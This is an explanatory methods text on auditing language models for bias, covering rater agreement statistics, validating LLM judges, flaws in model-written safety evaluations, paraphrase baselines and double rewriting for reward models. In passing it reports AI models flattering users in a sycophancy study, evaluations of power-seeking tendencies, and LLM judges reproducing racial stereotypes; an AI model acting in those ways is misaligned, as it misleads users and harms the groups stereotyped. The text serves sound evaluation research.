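Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (2017), an article on how kappa behaves when one category is very common, gives 0.6 as the usual threshold for high agreement, and these raters' kappa is far below that.

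Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead. As Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it,

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ, the observed disagreement, is 0.16 here. Dₑ, the disagreement expected by chance, is the probability that two verdicts drawn at random from all 200 would differ, about 0.212. Alpha is therefore about 0.25, almost the same as kappa.

Alpha is more useful for graded ratings because it can weight small disagreements less than large ones. It also works with more than two raters and with missing ratings. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), three people scored how well a student-advice chatbot's answers kept to its source documents. Alpha was 0.894, while Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for several raters, was 0.848 because it counted neighbouring scores as full disagreements. Alpha is the better choice for a seven-point anxiety scale,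 where raters will often differ by a point.

Some researchers think kappa is misleading when nearly every item gets the same verdict. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026), three experts agreed 99.0 percent of the time about the language of a model's responses, yet their average kappa was only 0.17. The researchers preferred Gwet's AC1, which for two categories estimates chance agreement as 2q(1 − q), where q is the share of one verdict, averaged across raters. In the example with 100 pairs, q is 0.88 and AC1 is about 0.80, which looks good even though kappa for the same verdicts looks poor.

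For an off-target check, the low figure is the more relevant one. The evaluator wants to find the flawed pairs, and these raters rarely agree on which pairs those are. When one of them calls a pair flawed, the other does so only a third of the time:

2 × 4 / (2 × 4 + 16) ≈ 0.33

The equivalent figure for clean pairs is 0.91. Reporting both, along with the four counts, tells a reader more than any single coefficient.

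Kappa becomes uninformative when flaws are extremely rare. In *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026), a study of whether models abandon correct answers under pressure, two of the researchers checked whether paraphrases of 690 questions kept their meaning. They agreed on all but two questions (99.7 percent agreement), but kappa was zero. Kappa is always zero when one rater gives every item the same verdict and the other doesn't. In such a case, the zero shows only that the audit had too few flawed paraphrases to test whether the raters could recognise one.

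### Deciding which pairs to keep

An evaluator who drops a pair if either rater objects will keep 80 of the 100 pairs, while one who drops a pair only if both object will keep 96. Which rule is better depends on the kind of mistakes the raters make, and the evaluator can't identify those mistakes from the verdicts alone.

Suppose neither rater ever rejects a clean pair, but each misses some flawed ones, independently of the other. Then all 12 pairs that rater A rejected are flawed, and rater B caught 4 of them, or a third. If B catches a third of all flawed pairs, B's 12 rejections imply a total of 36. The raters found 20 of these between them, so the other 16 are among the 80 pairs that both called clean. Even the stricter rule, which keeps only those 80 pairs, would leave one flawed pair in every five.

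Now suppose that both raters catch every flaw but sometimes reject a clean pair. Then at most 4 pairs are flawed, all 80 that both raters accepted are clean, and the stricter rule discards 16 clean pairs without removing any more flawed ones.

To find out whether raters are missing flaws or reporting ones that aren't there, the evaluator can mix in some pairs with deliberate flaws and some that a program has confirmed to be clean. Raters who catch nine out of ten planted flaws have probably not missed many others, unless the planted ones are more obvious. If the evaluator can't run this test, it is usually safer to drop any pair that a rater flags, because a generator can easily replace it, while a flawed pair that stays in may bias the result.

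### Why raters disagree

Carelessness usually shows up as one rater who disagrees with everyone else. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, eight raters applied a checklist to extracts from medical records. A few items had low agreement, and the researchers traced most of the disagreement to a single rater. Such a rater needs more training and some practice pairs with feedback, followed by a fresh set of ratings.

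The evaluator should show each rater a few pairs twice to help tell whether a rater who disagrees with the others is being careless. Raters who contradict their own earlier verdicts are inattentive or unsure, but a rater who gives the same minority verdict both times may be reading the text differently from the others.

If the definition of an attribute is vague, careful raters will disagree about that attribute while agreeing on the rest. *When AI Becomes Routine* (2026) examined ten years of Korean commentary on the board game Go. Two people coded 100 sentences for several features. Their kappa was between 0.72 and 0.89 for most features but only 0.42 for friction with the AI's judgement. The researchers reread all eight sentences the coders had disagreed on. One was about how much of the game was left rather than about the AI, and the transcription software had cut another short.

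In *Knowledge After Collapse*, two raters agreed 93.5 percent of the time on the content of a model's answer but only 77.5 percent on how firmly the model had committed to it. The raters differed in how they treated the answer's wording and the data fields that came with it. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) dropped an ambiguous rating called "overspecification" from its final audit after low agreement in a pilot.

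If raters interpret the question differently, retraining them won't help. One rater may call a patient anxious because she mentions being worried, and another because she describes alarming symptoms. The evaluator should ask about worry and symptoms separately, add an example of each, and collect new ratings. Having raters discuss their old disagreements until they all agree doesn't show that new raters would reach the same verdicts.

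Some disagreements come from real differences in how groups read a text. In African American Vernacular English, a stressed "been" means something has been true for a long time, so "he been sick" can describe a long illness. Writing doesn't show the stress, and many people who don't speak the dialect would read the sentence as an informal version of "he has been sick". Suppose ten people rate these two sentences as a pair, and only two speak the dialect. If those two report a difference in duration and the other eight don't, the majority calls the pair clean.

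A majority vote usually filters out random slips, because different raters make them on different pairs, but it can't correct for a difference between groups, because the same people are outvoted every time. Recruiting a hundred raters in the same proportions would only make the wrong verdict seem more certain. The evaluator should recruit enough people from each relevant group and report the results by group. In this example, 0 of 8 raters who don't speak the dialect and 2 of 2 who do see a flaw. If the evaluation is about patients who write in the dialect, the speakers' reading should decide whether the two texts mean the same thing.

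An overall agreement rate can't identify pairs that groups of raters read differently. For *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn of a conversation, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the turns. An LLM judge matched the human verdict better where people agreed more, and the researchers conclude that disagreement is a valid measure of an item's difficulty. That may be true of their data, but raters can also disagree about a pair that they all find easy, because each group reads it differently.

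### Validating an LLM judge

*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) shows a good way to test a judge before relying on it. Two people coded 200 of its 17,930 conversation turns. The researchers decided in advance to accept a model for a given label only if its agreement with the human answers was within 0.05 of the agreement between the two people. A mid-priced model passed for ten of the twelve labels, and a stronger model passed for the other two. Both models then labelled all the turns, with a kappa between 0.64 and 0.89 on the ten labels they shared.

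An LLM judge can agree well with human raters overall and still miss many of the rare cases. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of flattery and undue agreement in Google's Gemini models, an LLM judge reached a kappa of 0.78 with the combined human ratings but missed 3 of the 9 responses that people had called sycophantic. The human ratings were also unreliable, since the raters' average kappa with one another was 0.58 on the yes-or-no verdict and 0.21 on the five-point score. A judge used to find flawed pairs should therefore be tested on a set that contains many of them.

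It can also agree well with people overall but make different mistakes in the two conditions. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, asked 19 models yes-or-no questions about texts that matched except for a cue to race. One experiment varied the first names in 211 short biographies. The other used 35 texts, each written in both standard English and African American Vernacular English.

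Dialect had much larger effects than names. On average, the models labeled a text professional in tone 77 percentage points less often when it was in dialect, a significant difference for all 19 models. They labeled the writer angry 15 points more often. All 19 leaned this way, but the difference was significant for only 9. In the names experiment, the models labeled people with Black-associated names self-disciplined 6 points less often, and aggressive about 1 point more often, than people with White-associated names. Of the 2,964 comparisons in that experiment, 116 were significant after correction for multiple tests.

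The direction could also depend on the cue. All 19 models rated people with Black-associated names as more hireable, by 3 points on average, but all 19 rated writers of the dialect texts as less hireable, by about 30 points. Törnberg suspects that developers have trained models against the kind of hiring bias auditors most often look for.

An LLM judge may therefore report an off-target difference that its own stereotype created. For example, it may rate the dialect version of a text as angrier when the rewriter changed only the dialect. An evaluator would naturally soften that version until the ratings match, but this would make the writer actually sound calmer, so the pair would then differ in tone as well as dialect.

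When a program can swap the cue, the evaluator can estimate how much of a rating difference comes from the judge's response to the cue itself. Suppose the judge rates the women's versions of some generated pairs 0.40 points more anxious than the men's. A program then copies the men's texts and changes only the gender words. If the judge rates these copies 0.25 points more anxious than the originals, it is responding to gender, because nothing else has changed. The remaining 0.15 points are an estimate of the effect of the rewriter's other changes, assuming the two effects add.

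The tested model may have the same stereotype as the judge and recommend sending women home because it associates women with anxiety. That association is part of how gender affects the model, so the evaluator shouldn't edit the texts to remove it. For dialect, no program can change the cue without changing other words, so the evaluator needs human raters, including people who speak the dialect.

Törnberg argues that comparing a small sample of a model's labels with human ones is unlikely to expose these biases. This is convincing for names, because with 100 texts in each condition and rates near 50 percent, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points, larger than any of the gaps above for Black-associated names. A 77-point gap, however, would be obvious even in a small sample if someone calculated the judge's errors separately for each condition. But Törnberg's result doesn't show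 that people would rate the two versions alike. Many human readers look down on the dialect too, so a prejudiced rating may accurately measure how a text comes across to them.

### When judges contradict each other

Two judges can also reach opposite conclusions from the same data. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) generated mental-health questions that varied in writing style and patient details. Three small models answered the questions and three small models judged the answers, with a version of Llama 3 in both groups. Among other things, the judges assessed whether an answer advised the patient to seek medical care.

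For one set of answers, the judge OLMo 2 found this advice more often after questions that lacked detail than after detailed ones, while Qwen2.5 found it less often. Both differences were statistically significant, so two researchers who each used only one of these judges would have reported opposite results. This contradiction concerned writing style; the researchers found no significant differences between genders or races in the treatment advice.

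Agreement between the judges was very low, with an average kappa of 0.118. Llama and OLMo agreed only 31 percent of the time on whether answers advised patients to manage their symptoms at home, because Llama labeled nearly every answer "yes". They agreed 97.6 percent of the time on whether answers recommended tests or specialists, but kappa was zero because both labeled almost every answer "no" and they didn't agree on the exceptions.

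Liu and colleagues recommend using several judges and publishing how well they agree. Stronger models would probably agree more often, but the advice is easy to follow. It guards against the quirks of one model, but not against a bias they all share. All 19 of Törnberg's models gave the dialect texts lower scores for professional tone, so an evaluator who used five of them would have been reassured by agreement that came from a shared stereotype.

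### When one model writes, checks and scores

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing*, used GPT-5.2 at almost every stage of a large fairness benchmark. They took existing test items that mention one attribute, such as gender, and had the model add others, so that a "female employee" became an "older female employee". GPT-5.2 then checked the results, and 479,066 items remained. It also scored the output for bias in tasks where a tested model continues a text or conversation.

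Using one model throughout is cheap and keeps the procedure consistent. The edits were less risky than free rewrites because the instructions allowed GPT-5.2 only to insert a given phrase at a chosen place, which a program can verify. But a model that treats a phrase as natural when writing it will probably also rate it as natural when checking it.

The check was also narrower than its description. Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 confirmed that each edit was minimal and caused no conflict in meaning, but in their published prompts they asked it to look only for logical or physical impossibilities and broken sentences. An edit that produced "child female employee" would fail, but one that was awkward or revealed the expected answer could pass.

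The main protection against cue leakage was an audit by two experts, who checked a random 10 percent of the remaining items for leakage, unnatural phrasing, changes in meaning and inconsistent attributes. A senior expert settled their disagreements. Agreement between the two experts was high, with a kappa of 0.897, and 93.5 percent of the audited items passed.

The high kappa shows that the experts applied similar standards, but it doesn't show that GPT-5.2 applied the same ones. If the sample is representative, about 31,000 of the 479,066 items have a flaw that GPT-5.2 let through. These flaws matter most if they are more common in some groups than in others. If phrases such as "White employee" fail more often than others, the awkward wording could be mistaken for an effect of race. An audit should report its pass rate for each inserted attribute.

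Zhang and colleagues also tested the scoring. Human ratings matched GPT-5.2's on whether an added attribute raised or lowered the bias score in 35 of 40 cases. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's scores for the same outputs matched GPT-5.2's in 32 of 40. Both models scored most cases as increases, so chance would have produced about 26 matches between them, and kappa is only about 0.43. For DeepSeek-V3.2-Chat, adding "male" raised the bias score by 4.47 points when GPT-5.2 was the judge, lowered it by 3.59 when DeepSeek-V4-Pro was, and raised it by 0.89 when humans did the rating.

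### Human checks on model-written evaluations

In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic published one of the best-known sets of test items written by a model. One part of the set has about 24,500 multiple-choice questions on traits that could make an AI system dangerous, such as a desire for power. People wrote roughly a third of these questions, and language models wrote the rest, which crowd workers spot-checked.

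*Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking*, a later review from a 2024 research training programme, found many problems that the spot checks had missed. A few answer choices included hints, such as "PICK THIS" or a note that one option showed the system seeking power. Some items had no question, and some appeared more than ten times.

Anyone reading an item would notice "PICK THIS" in it, but a spot check can easily miss rare flaws. If one item in 200 has such a hint, a random sample of 100 will contain none about 61 percent of the time. A program that searches every item for words like "hint" and "correct" works better.

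Other differences were common but hard for a reader to recognise as flaws. The human-written questions always ended with "Answer:" and the model-written ones never did, but someone who sees one question at a time has no reason to object to either format. A simple classifier using numerical representations of the text could tell the two sets of power-seeking questions apart 99 percent of the time. The reviewers found this hard when they read random examples, so human ratings alone would have overstated the quality of these sets.

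The reviewers also compared how models answered the human-written and model-written questions, which were supposed to measure the same traits. Averaged over 16 traits, Claude 3 Haiku's answers differed by 23 percentage points between the two sets, and GPT-3.5's by 14. The largest gap was for power-seeking, where Haiku chose the power-seeking answer to 25 percent of the human-written questions and 88 percent of the model-written ones.

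That last comparison may be unreliable because the reviewers also found that the answer key for power-seeking was inverted, marking the harmless option as the power-seeking one. They don't say whether they corrected this before calculating the percentages. If the 88 percent for the model-written questions came from an inverted key, the true figure would be 12 percent. The gap would then shrink from 63 points to 13 and reverse direction, with Haiku looking less power-seeking on the model-written questions.

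## Comparing the intended edit with a neutral rewording

A pair that passes every check on its text can still mislead, because language models sometimes change their answers when any wording changes. Suppose a program swaps only the gender words in 100 clinical questions, and the model gives different advice for 15 of them. If replacing "began" with "started" changes the advice for 14 of the same questions, gender may matter little more than any other wording, and reporting that the patient's gender changed the advice in 15 percent of cases could overstate its effect.

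Audits often report how many answers change after the intended edit, but not how many change after a neutral rewording. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) tested six models on 150 medical exam questions, adding each of six demographic descriptions in turn to the start of every question. In 1,097 of 5,400 cases (20.3 percent), the model's answer differed from its answer to the question alone. That rate combines the effect of the patient's group with the effect of adding any opening phrase.

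Models differ in how much they respond to neutral rewording. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 50 open models and found that larger and fine-tuned ones were less sensitive. Some of the sensitivity in earlier studies came from the scoring. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) compared LLM judges with fixed scoring rules, which can fail to recognise a correct answer in an unexpected form. Across prompts, the rankings of four open models had a correlation of only 0.31 when scored by the rules, but 0.92 when scored by the judges. When an answer changes, an evaluator should therefore first check that the model's decision changed and not just the format of its answer.

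Models can also respond differently to identical text. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran a clinical agent ten times on each of 16 invented cases. For their main model, two runs of the same case led to different actions 8.7 percent of the time, with rates ranging from 2.2 percent for sending the patient to intensive care to 17.9 percent for caution about controlled drugs. Turning off the random choice of words removed these differences in three of the four models they ran on their own hardware. But a model that always gives the same answer to the same text can still answer a paraphrase differently, so repeated runs can't replace a test of rewording.

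### A paraphrase of the same size

Yang and colleagues compare each targeted edit, such as a gender swap, with a paraphrase of the same original text. They first calculate what share of the text's tokens (the words and word fragments a model reads) the targeted edit changes. GPT-5.2 then rewrites the original, keeping its meaning and changing about the same share. It gets up to 50 attempts to come within half a percentage point of the target. If it never does, they normally keep the closest attempt that changes fewer tokens than the target. In one item, a 28-year-old woman asks about arm pain she sometimes gets when she sneezes. The gender swap changes one token out of 58, and so does the paraphrase, which turns a "somewhat intense ache" into a "fairly intense" one.

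The size of the paraphrase matters because models respond more to bigger changes. When Yang and colleagues paraphrased 5 percent of the tokens in a set of medical cases, Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer about home care in 6 percent of the cases. When they paraphrased 60 percent of the tokens, it changed its answer in 14 percent. Comparing a one-word swap with a heavy paraphrase would therefore understate the effect of the swap, and comparing a complete change of style with a light paraphrase would overstate the effect of the style.

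The next step is to score how far each edit moved the model's answer and take the difference for each item:

Δᵢ = d(pᵢ, pᵢ′) − d(pᵢ, pᵢ″)

Here pᵢ is the original text, pᵢ′ the version with the targeted edit, pᵢ″ the paraphrase, and d the divergence between the model's answers to two texts. A one-sided paired t-test checks whether Δ is above zero on average. Pairing by item is useful because any edit can change the model's answer to a borderline case, while few edits will change its answer to an obvious one.

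### Shifts that don't change the answer

The simplest score is the flip rate, the share of items for which the model's answer changes. It doesn't count shifts in probability that leave the most likely answer the same. If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85, the answer is still "yes". A much smaller fall, from 0.51 to 0.49, changes the answer and counts as a flip.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) uses the probabilities themselves. It measures how far two sets of answer probabilities, P and Q, lie from their average, M:

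JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

KL(P‖M) = Σ P(k) × log₂[P(k) / M(k)]

The sum runs over the possible answers k. The JSD is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 if no answer has a nonzero probability in both. It is about 0.02 for the fall from 0.95 to 0.85 and about 0.0003 for the fall from 0.51 to 0.49.

In simulations by Yang and colleagues, tests based on JSD reliably detected moderate effects that tests based on flip rates almost always missed. The gap was widest when a model almost always gave the same answer. On one of their medical questions, Llama 3.1 8B answered "yes" in 99 of 100 cases, which left almost no flips to count. However, JSD requires the model's answer probabilities, which some companies don't provide and which mean little for a long free-text reply.

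### Gender swaps in medical questions

MedQA is a set of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. Yang and colleagues removed questions in which gender is relevant to the diagnosis and kept 919. An 8-billion-parameter version of the DeepSeek-R1 model changed 14.9 percent of its answers after a gender swap and 14.1 percent after a matched paraphrase (p = 0.27). The average Jensen-Shannon divergence was also nearly the same, at 0.101 and 0.096.

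A 70-billion-parameter version was steadier overall but responded more to the gender swap than to the paraphrase. It changed 7.4 percent of its answers after the swap and 6.0 percent after the paraphrase (p = 0.038), and the JSD was also higher after the swap (0.041 against 0.032, p = 0.016). The difference in changed answers is about 13 of 919 questions. An audit that reported only the 7.4 percent would have been right that gender had an effect but would have overstated its size several times over.

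The smaller model's result doesn't show that gender had no effect. The p-value implies a standard error of about 1.3 points for the 0.8-point difference, so the 90 percent interval runs from roughly −1.4 to 3.0 points. An evaluator who had set a margin of 2 points in advance couldn't have declared the two edits equivalent.

The second medical reanalysis concerns a finding by Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025). In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, they had Llama 3 8B rewrite patient cases by swapping the patient's gender, removing it, adding uncertain language ("maybe", "I think") or adding colourful language ("wow", "really"). Models and medical students then answered three questions about each case: whether the patient could manage at home, should see a clinician, and needed resources such as tests. The models' answers depended more on gender and style than the students' did, so Gourabathina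 and colleagues concluded that models are more sensitive to both.

Yang and colleagues repeated this with 100 cases and two Llama 3.1 models, adding matched paraphrases. Four edits, three questions, two models and five measures of change gave 120 tests. Only 5 were significant after correction for multiple testing, all for colourful language on the 8B model. On that model, colourful language changed the answer about home care 17 percentage points more often than the paraphrase did. Neither gender edit produced more change than the paraphrase on any question or measure.

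They also compared each edit with repeated runs of the unchanged text. For each edit and baseline, the table shows how many of the six combinations of question and model had a significant effect. For the paraphrase, a combination counted if at least one of five measures was significant.

| Edit | More than repeated runs | More than a matched paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Gender swapped | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
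| Gender removed | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Uncertain language | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Colourful language | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Total | 14 of 24 | 2 of 24 |

Of the 14 effects that exceeded sampling noise, 12 did not exceed the paraphrase baseline. Yang and colleagues warn that the baseline may not account for all 12, because the comparison with repeated runs used sampled answers and a less strict test.

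The reanalysis removes the reason for attributing the models' changed answers to gender. It doesn't affect the comparison with people, because the medical students never saw the paraphrases. Models may well be more sensitive than people to any change in wording.

### How neutral is the paraphrase?

A paraphrase can change the meaning, and in medicine small changes matter. Even the one-word example is debatable, since some readers will take a "fairly intense" ache to be worse than a "somewhat intense" one. Longer paraphrases are riskier. GPT-5.2 had to make a very large change to match the colourful version of the sneezing question. Its paraphrase describes the pain as "more of an ache than a sharp stab" and adds a question about whether to "consider this urgent". Neither detail was in the original, and both could affect the decision whether the patient needs to be seen.

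Yang and colleagues reply that such changes make their test conservative. If the paraphrases alter the meaning, they move the answers more than a truly neutral edit would, so the targeted edit needs a larger effect to reach significance. That makes a significant result more convincing, but it also means the test could miss real effects, and most of their results aren't significant. This weakens the finding that uncertain language had no special effect.

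The paraphrases could also be too small. For the gender edits, 196 of 200 paraphrases came within half a point of the target. When the targeted edit changed more than 20 percent of the tokens, as nearly all the style edits did, only 43 of 196 paraphrases came that close, and the rest all changed too little. Smaller paraphrases make it easier for the targeted edit to show a larger effect, so this can't explain the null results, but it may have contributed to the positive result for colourful language.

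An evaluator can deal with much of this by putting the paraphrases through the same off-target checks as the targeted versions. Writing several paraphrases of each text would also help, because a single one may be unrepresentative by chance. Yang and colleagues suggest going further and comparing the targeted edit with a distribution of acceptable small edits.

### A neutral edit with a direction of its own

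Q-Pain is a set of descriptions of invented patients in pain, with slots for race, gender and name. Its creators reported in 2021 that GPT-2 and GPT-3 treated some groups differently. Yang and colleagues reran GPT-2 Large on 50 of the cases, comparing every pair among eight combinations of race and gender. Of the 28 differences in how readily the model refused treatment, 5 were significant after correction. In three of these, the model refused treatment to Asian men more often than to Hispanic men, Black men or Asian women.

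For 4 of the 5, a matched paraphrase also shifted the model's answers significantly. Across all 28 comparisons, paraphrasing did so in 18, more often than changing the patient's race or gender did. This casts doubt on the original interpretation, but it doesn't directly test whether race had the larger effect, because two significant effects can differ in size.

A further analysis estimated the direction of the effect by comparing a non-White patient's version with a neutral edit of the White patient's version. GPT-2 Large's log odds of treating the Asian patient were 0.087 lower when the neutral edit added an irrelevant sentence (p < 0.001) and 0.004 lower when it was a matched paraphrase (p = 0.43). The other ten combinations of model, race and baseline, including all eight for the newer Qwen3 models, showed no significant effect in the direction tested.

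The GPT-2 results also suggest a weakness in this design. Replacing the added sentence with the paraphrase raised the estimate by 0.083 for both Asian and Black patients (from 0.034 to 0.117 for Black patients). The most likely explanation is that the paraphrases made the model recommend treatment less often than the added sentence did. Because all the swaps ran from White to non-White, any such effect of the neutral edit was counted as part of the effect of race. It would cancel if half of the swaps ran the other way.

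### Checking that the method can detect an effect

A method that explains away most findings might be unable to detect any effect, so Yang and colleagues tested theirs with two controls. For the positive control, they swapped the gender in the medical cases and asked the Llama models "Is this patient male?" The 8B model changed its answer in 87 percent of cases and the 70B model in 96 percent, far more than after a paraphrase. For the negative control, they made the patient a year older and asked the same question. On the 8B model, the effect was not significant on four of the five measures and was borderline on the fifth (p = 0.046).

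These controls rule out gross failures, but a real bias would be much subtler than a reversed answer to a direct question about gender. Planting an effect of known, modest size is more informative. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, a study of hiring, lending and medical decisions, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) injected a disparity of 0.5 and recovered 0.48.

Yang and colleagues come closer to a realistic test with Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies. They had two Qwen3 models decide whether each of 4,472 people was a professor or a nurse, then swapped the gender in every biography. They expected that making the person a woman would lower the odds of "professor", and fitted

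Δᵢ = β × dᵢ + error

Δ is the difference in log odds between the swapped biography and its neutral edit, and d is +1 if the swap made the person a woman and −1 if it made them a man. The estimate of β was about −0.5 for both models, whether the neutral edit was a paraphrase or an added sentence, and was very unlikely to be due to chance.

A shift of half a log-odds unit would lower an even chance of "professor" to about 38 percent. Few biographies were close to even, because the log odds typically varied by 15 to 20 units from one to the next. The gender swap therefore changed the larger model's answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than the paraphrase did. In a smaller set of 1,724 biographies, the swap no longer flipped the smaller model's answer significantly more often than the paraphrase did (p = 0.093), although β was as clear as before.

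### Size without direction

The discrimination dataset from Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) is the hardest case to interpret. Their paper, *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, scored a model by the average difference in the log odds of "yes" between a given group and a 60-year-old white man. A score of +1 corresponds to raising a 50 percent chance of a favourable decision to 73 percent.

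Yang and colleagues gave the 70 scenarios to Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, with 14 contrasts that each changed the man's gender, race or age. On the larger model, the score was +1.00 for Black people, +0.70 for non-binary people and −0.72 for 100-year-olds, much like the pattern Tamkin and colleagues found in Claude 2.0. But after correction, none of the 14 contrasts had a significantly larger effect than a matched paraphrase on either model. The smallest p-value was 0.007, above the threshold of about 0.0036.

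None of the five measures behind that result captures which group an answer favours. Suppose making the applicant Black raises the log odds of "yes" by 1 in all 70 scenarios, while a paraphrase raises them by 1 in half the scenarios and lowers them by 1 in the other half. If every decision starts at even odds, the two edits produce identical JSDs and the paired test finds no difference between them, even though the first edit favours Black applicants every time and the paraphrase has no average effect on the log odds.

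Yang and colleagues left out their regression here because the contrasts have no natural opposite direction, but a signed average doesn't need one. Tamkin and colleagues used signed differences from the start. They also had a language model rewrite the scenarios in the first person, as lists of pros and cons, in emotional language and with typos. The size of Claude's preferences varied, but their direction stayed the same, which is good evidence that the preferences didn't depend on one way of phrasing the question. For the Llama models, the useful comparison would be between the signed averages for the demographic versions and those for the paraphrases, but Yang and colleagues report only the demographic ones.

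The flaws in the dataset's texts complicate the comparison further. Yang and colleagues matched each paraphrase to the full difference between two versions of a scenario, so accidental differences, such as the varying descriptions of the military recruit, presumably made the paraphrases larger too. The test then compares race plus accidental rewording with an equal amount of deliberate rewording, which makes an effect of race harder to detect. It also can't remove a leak that consistently favours one group, because it matches the number of changed tokens but not their meaning. With Christian and Mazor's strict templates, a paraphrase could match the change of race or gender alone.

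Bellibatlu and colleagues show how little a directional effect adds to a flip rate. For a yes-or-no decision with one run of each version, the expected flip rate is

(f₀ + f₁) / 2 + δ²

where f₀ and f₁ are the rates at which the model disagrees with itself on each version, and δ is the difference in the probability of "yes". Suppose a model sends the man with chest tightness home half the time and the woman 60 percent of the time. Repeated runs disagree 50 percent of the time for the man and 48 percent for the woman, an average of 49 percent. The man's and the woman's versions disagree 50 percent of the time. A 10-point difference in care has added a single point to the flip rate.

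The direction of the flips is much more informative. In 400 such pairs, we would expect the model to send only the woman home in 120 and only the man in 80. If gender made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur only about once in 200 tries. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore recommend a signed paired test and warn against treating a flip rate within the range of noise as evidence of fairness.

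Opposite effects can cancel out in a signed average, so an evaluator needs to check both the size and the direction of the change. Comparing its size with the change caused by a paraphrase shows whether the model is especially sensitive to the attribute, and its direction shows whether one group does worse. If changing a patient's gender alters as many diagnoses as a paraphrase does, and neither gender does worse on average, the model is still too unstable to trust with a diagnosis, but it would be wrong to call the fault discrimination.

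### A pain audit without paraphrases

Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, revisited Q-Pain in November 2026 with newer models. They tested 24 configurations of 17 models on six cases of their own, and most of those configurations on 50 Q-Pain cases. They conveyed race and sex with explicit labels or with names, but pronouns in the Q-Pain cases still revealed the patient's sex. None of the 1,386 comparisons with a White man was significant after correction across the whole study.

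The study compared a change of identity with a rerun of the identical prompt. It had no paraphrase baseline, and each set of cases used only one prompt wording. Changing the identity typically produced a difference half a percentage point larger than rerunning the prompt did, and at most 4.2 points larger.

The missing baseline matters less here than it would if Young and Matthews had reported widespread bias. A baseline mainly keeps an evaluator from mistaking a response to wording for a response to race, and these models showed little response to either. Equivalence tests are more useful for supporting a claim of no difference, and they ran them. All 574 differences in rated pain were equivalent to zero within one point on a 0-to-10 scale. On the Q-Pain cases, 237 of 238 were equivalent to zero within a quarter of a point.

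The results for opioids are less precise. With only six cases, the first part of the study was too small to rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in how often a model recommended a strong opioid. On the Q-Pain cases, 229 of 238 differences in how often a model offered an opioid were equivalent to zero within 10 points. But 9 of the 17 configurations offered one to White men at least 95 percent of the time, which left little room for other patients to be offered one more often.

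Six differences were significant within a single configuration, and all favoured Black patients. For instance, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning on offered opioids to Black men about 10 percentage points more often than to White men. All six appeared only when the prompt stated the patient's race. Testing a second wording of the prompt would have helped show whether the differences depended on one phrase.

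The design did include something like a neutral edit, because Young and Matthews gave each group two names in their own cases. The White men were Greg Baker and Todd Walsh. Gemma 3 12B rated the other groups' pain 0.13 points higher on average than Greg Baker's but only 0.01 points higher than Todd Walsh's. Swapping one White man's name for another changes the words but not the race or sex, and it is closer to the intended edit than a paraphrase could be. The difference is small, and Young and Matthews didn't test it formally. But an audit that used only Greg Baker would have suggested that Gemma rates other groups' pain higher than White men's.

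## Cancelling rewrite errors by rewriting twice

A paraphrase baseline leaves the unintended changes in the items, such as the "some nausea" in the woman's version of the clinical question. Double rewriting is meant to cancel such changes. The evaluator has the rewriter turn the woman back into a man, then compares the two model-written texts without using the original. The rewriter will probably keep "some nausea" on the second pass, so both patients will have the milder symptom. The method is most useful for attributes such as tone, which a template can't vary.

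Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) developed double rewriting in *RATE* to study reward models, which assign a numerical score to how good a response to a prompt is. Developers use these scores to train language models, so a reward model that gives long answers higher scores regardless of quality can lead to a language model that rambles. Reber and colleagues wanted to know how much an attribute such as length, sentiment or helpfulness changes the score by itself.

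### Three estimates of one effect

The simplest estimate is the average score of responses that have the attribute minus the average score of those that lack it. This difference also includes the effects of anything correlated with the attribute, such as typos that are more common in negative film reviews than in positive ones.

The other two estimates use a language model to add or remove the attribute. For a response y that has the attribute, they are

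single rewrite: R(y) − R(y₀)

double rewrite: R(y₀₁) − R(y₀)

and for a response that lacks it,

single rewrite: R(y₁) − R(y)

double rewrite: R(y₁) − R(y₁₀)

R is the score, and the subscripts give the rewrites in order, with 1 for adding the attribute and 0 for removing it. For example, y₀₁ is a response from which the rewriter removed the attribute and then put it back. RATE averages the double-rewrite differences over all the responses. It also reports separate averages for responses that started with the attribute and those that started without it, because making a helpful answer unhelpful may lower the score more than the reverse change raises it.

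To show why the second rewrite matters, Reber and colleagues used an attribute that should have no effect, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They put typos into 30 percent of the words in the reviews that started with a vowel. One of these began "It wsa great to see smoe". GPT-4o rewrote it to start with "Great", fixing the typos without being asked, and then rewrote it again to start with "It".

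| Text | Starts with a vowel | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

The single rewrite gives −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, as if the reward model penalized starting with a vowel. Double rewriting gives −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0, because both texts it compares have had their typos fixed.

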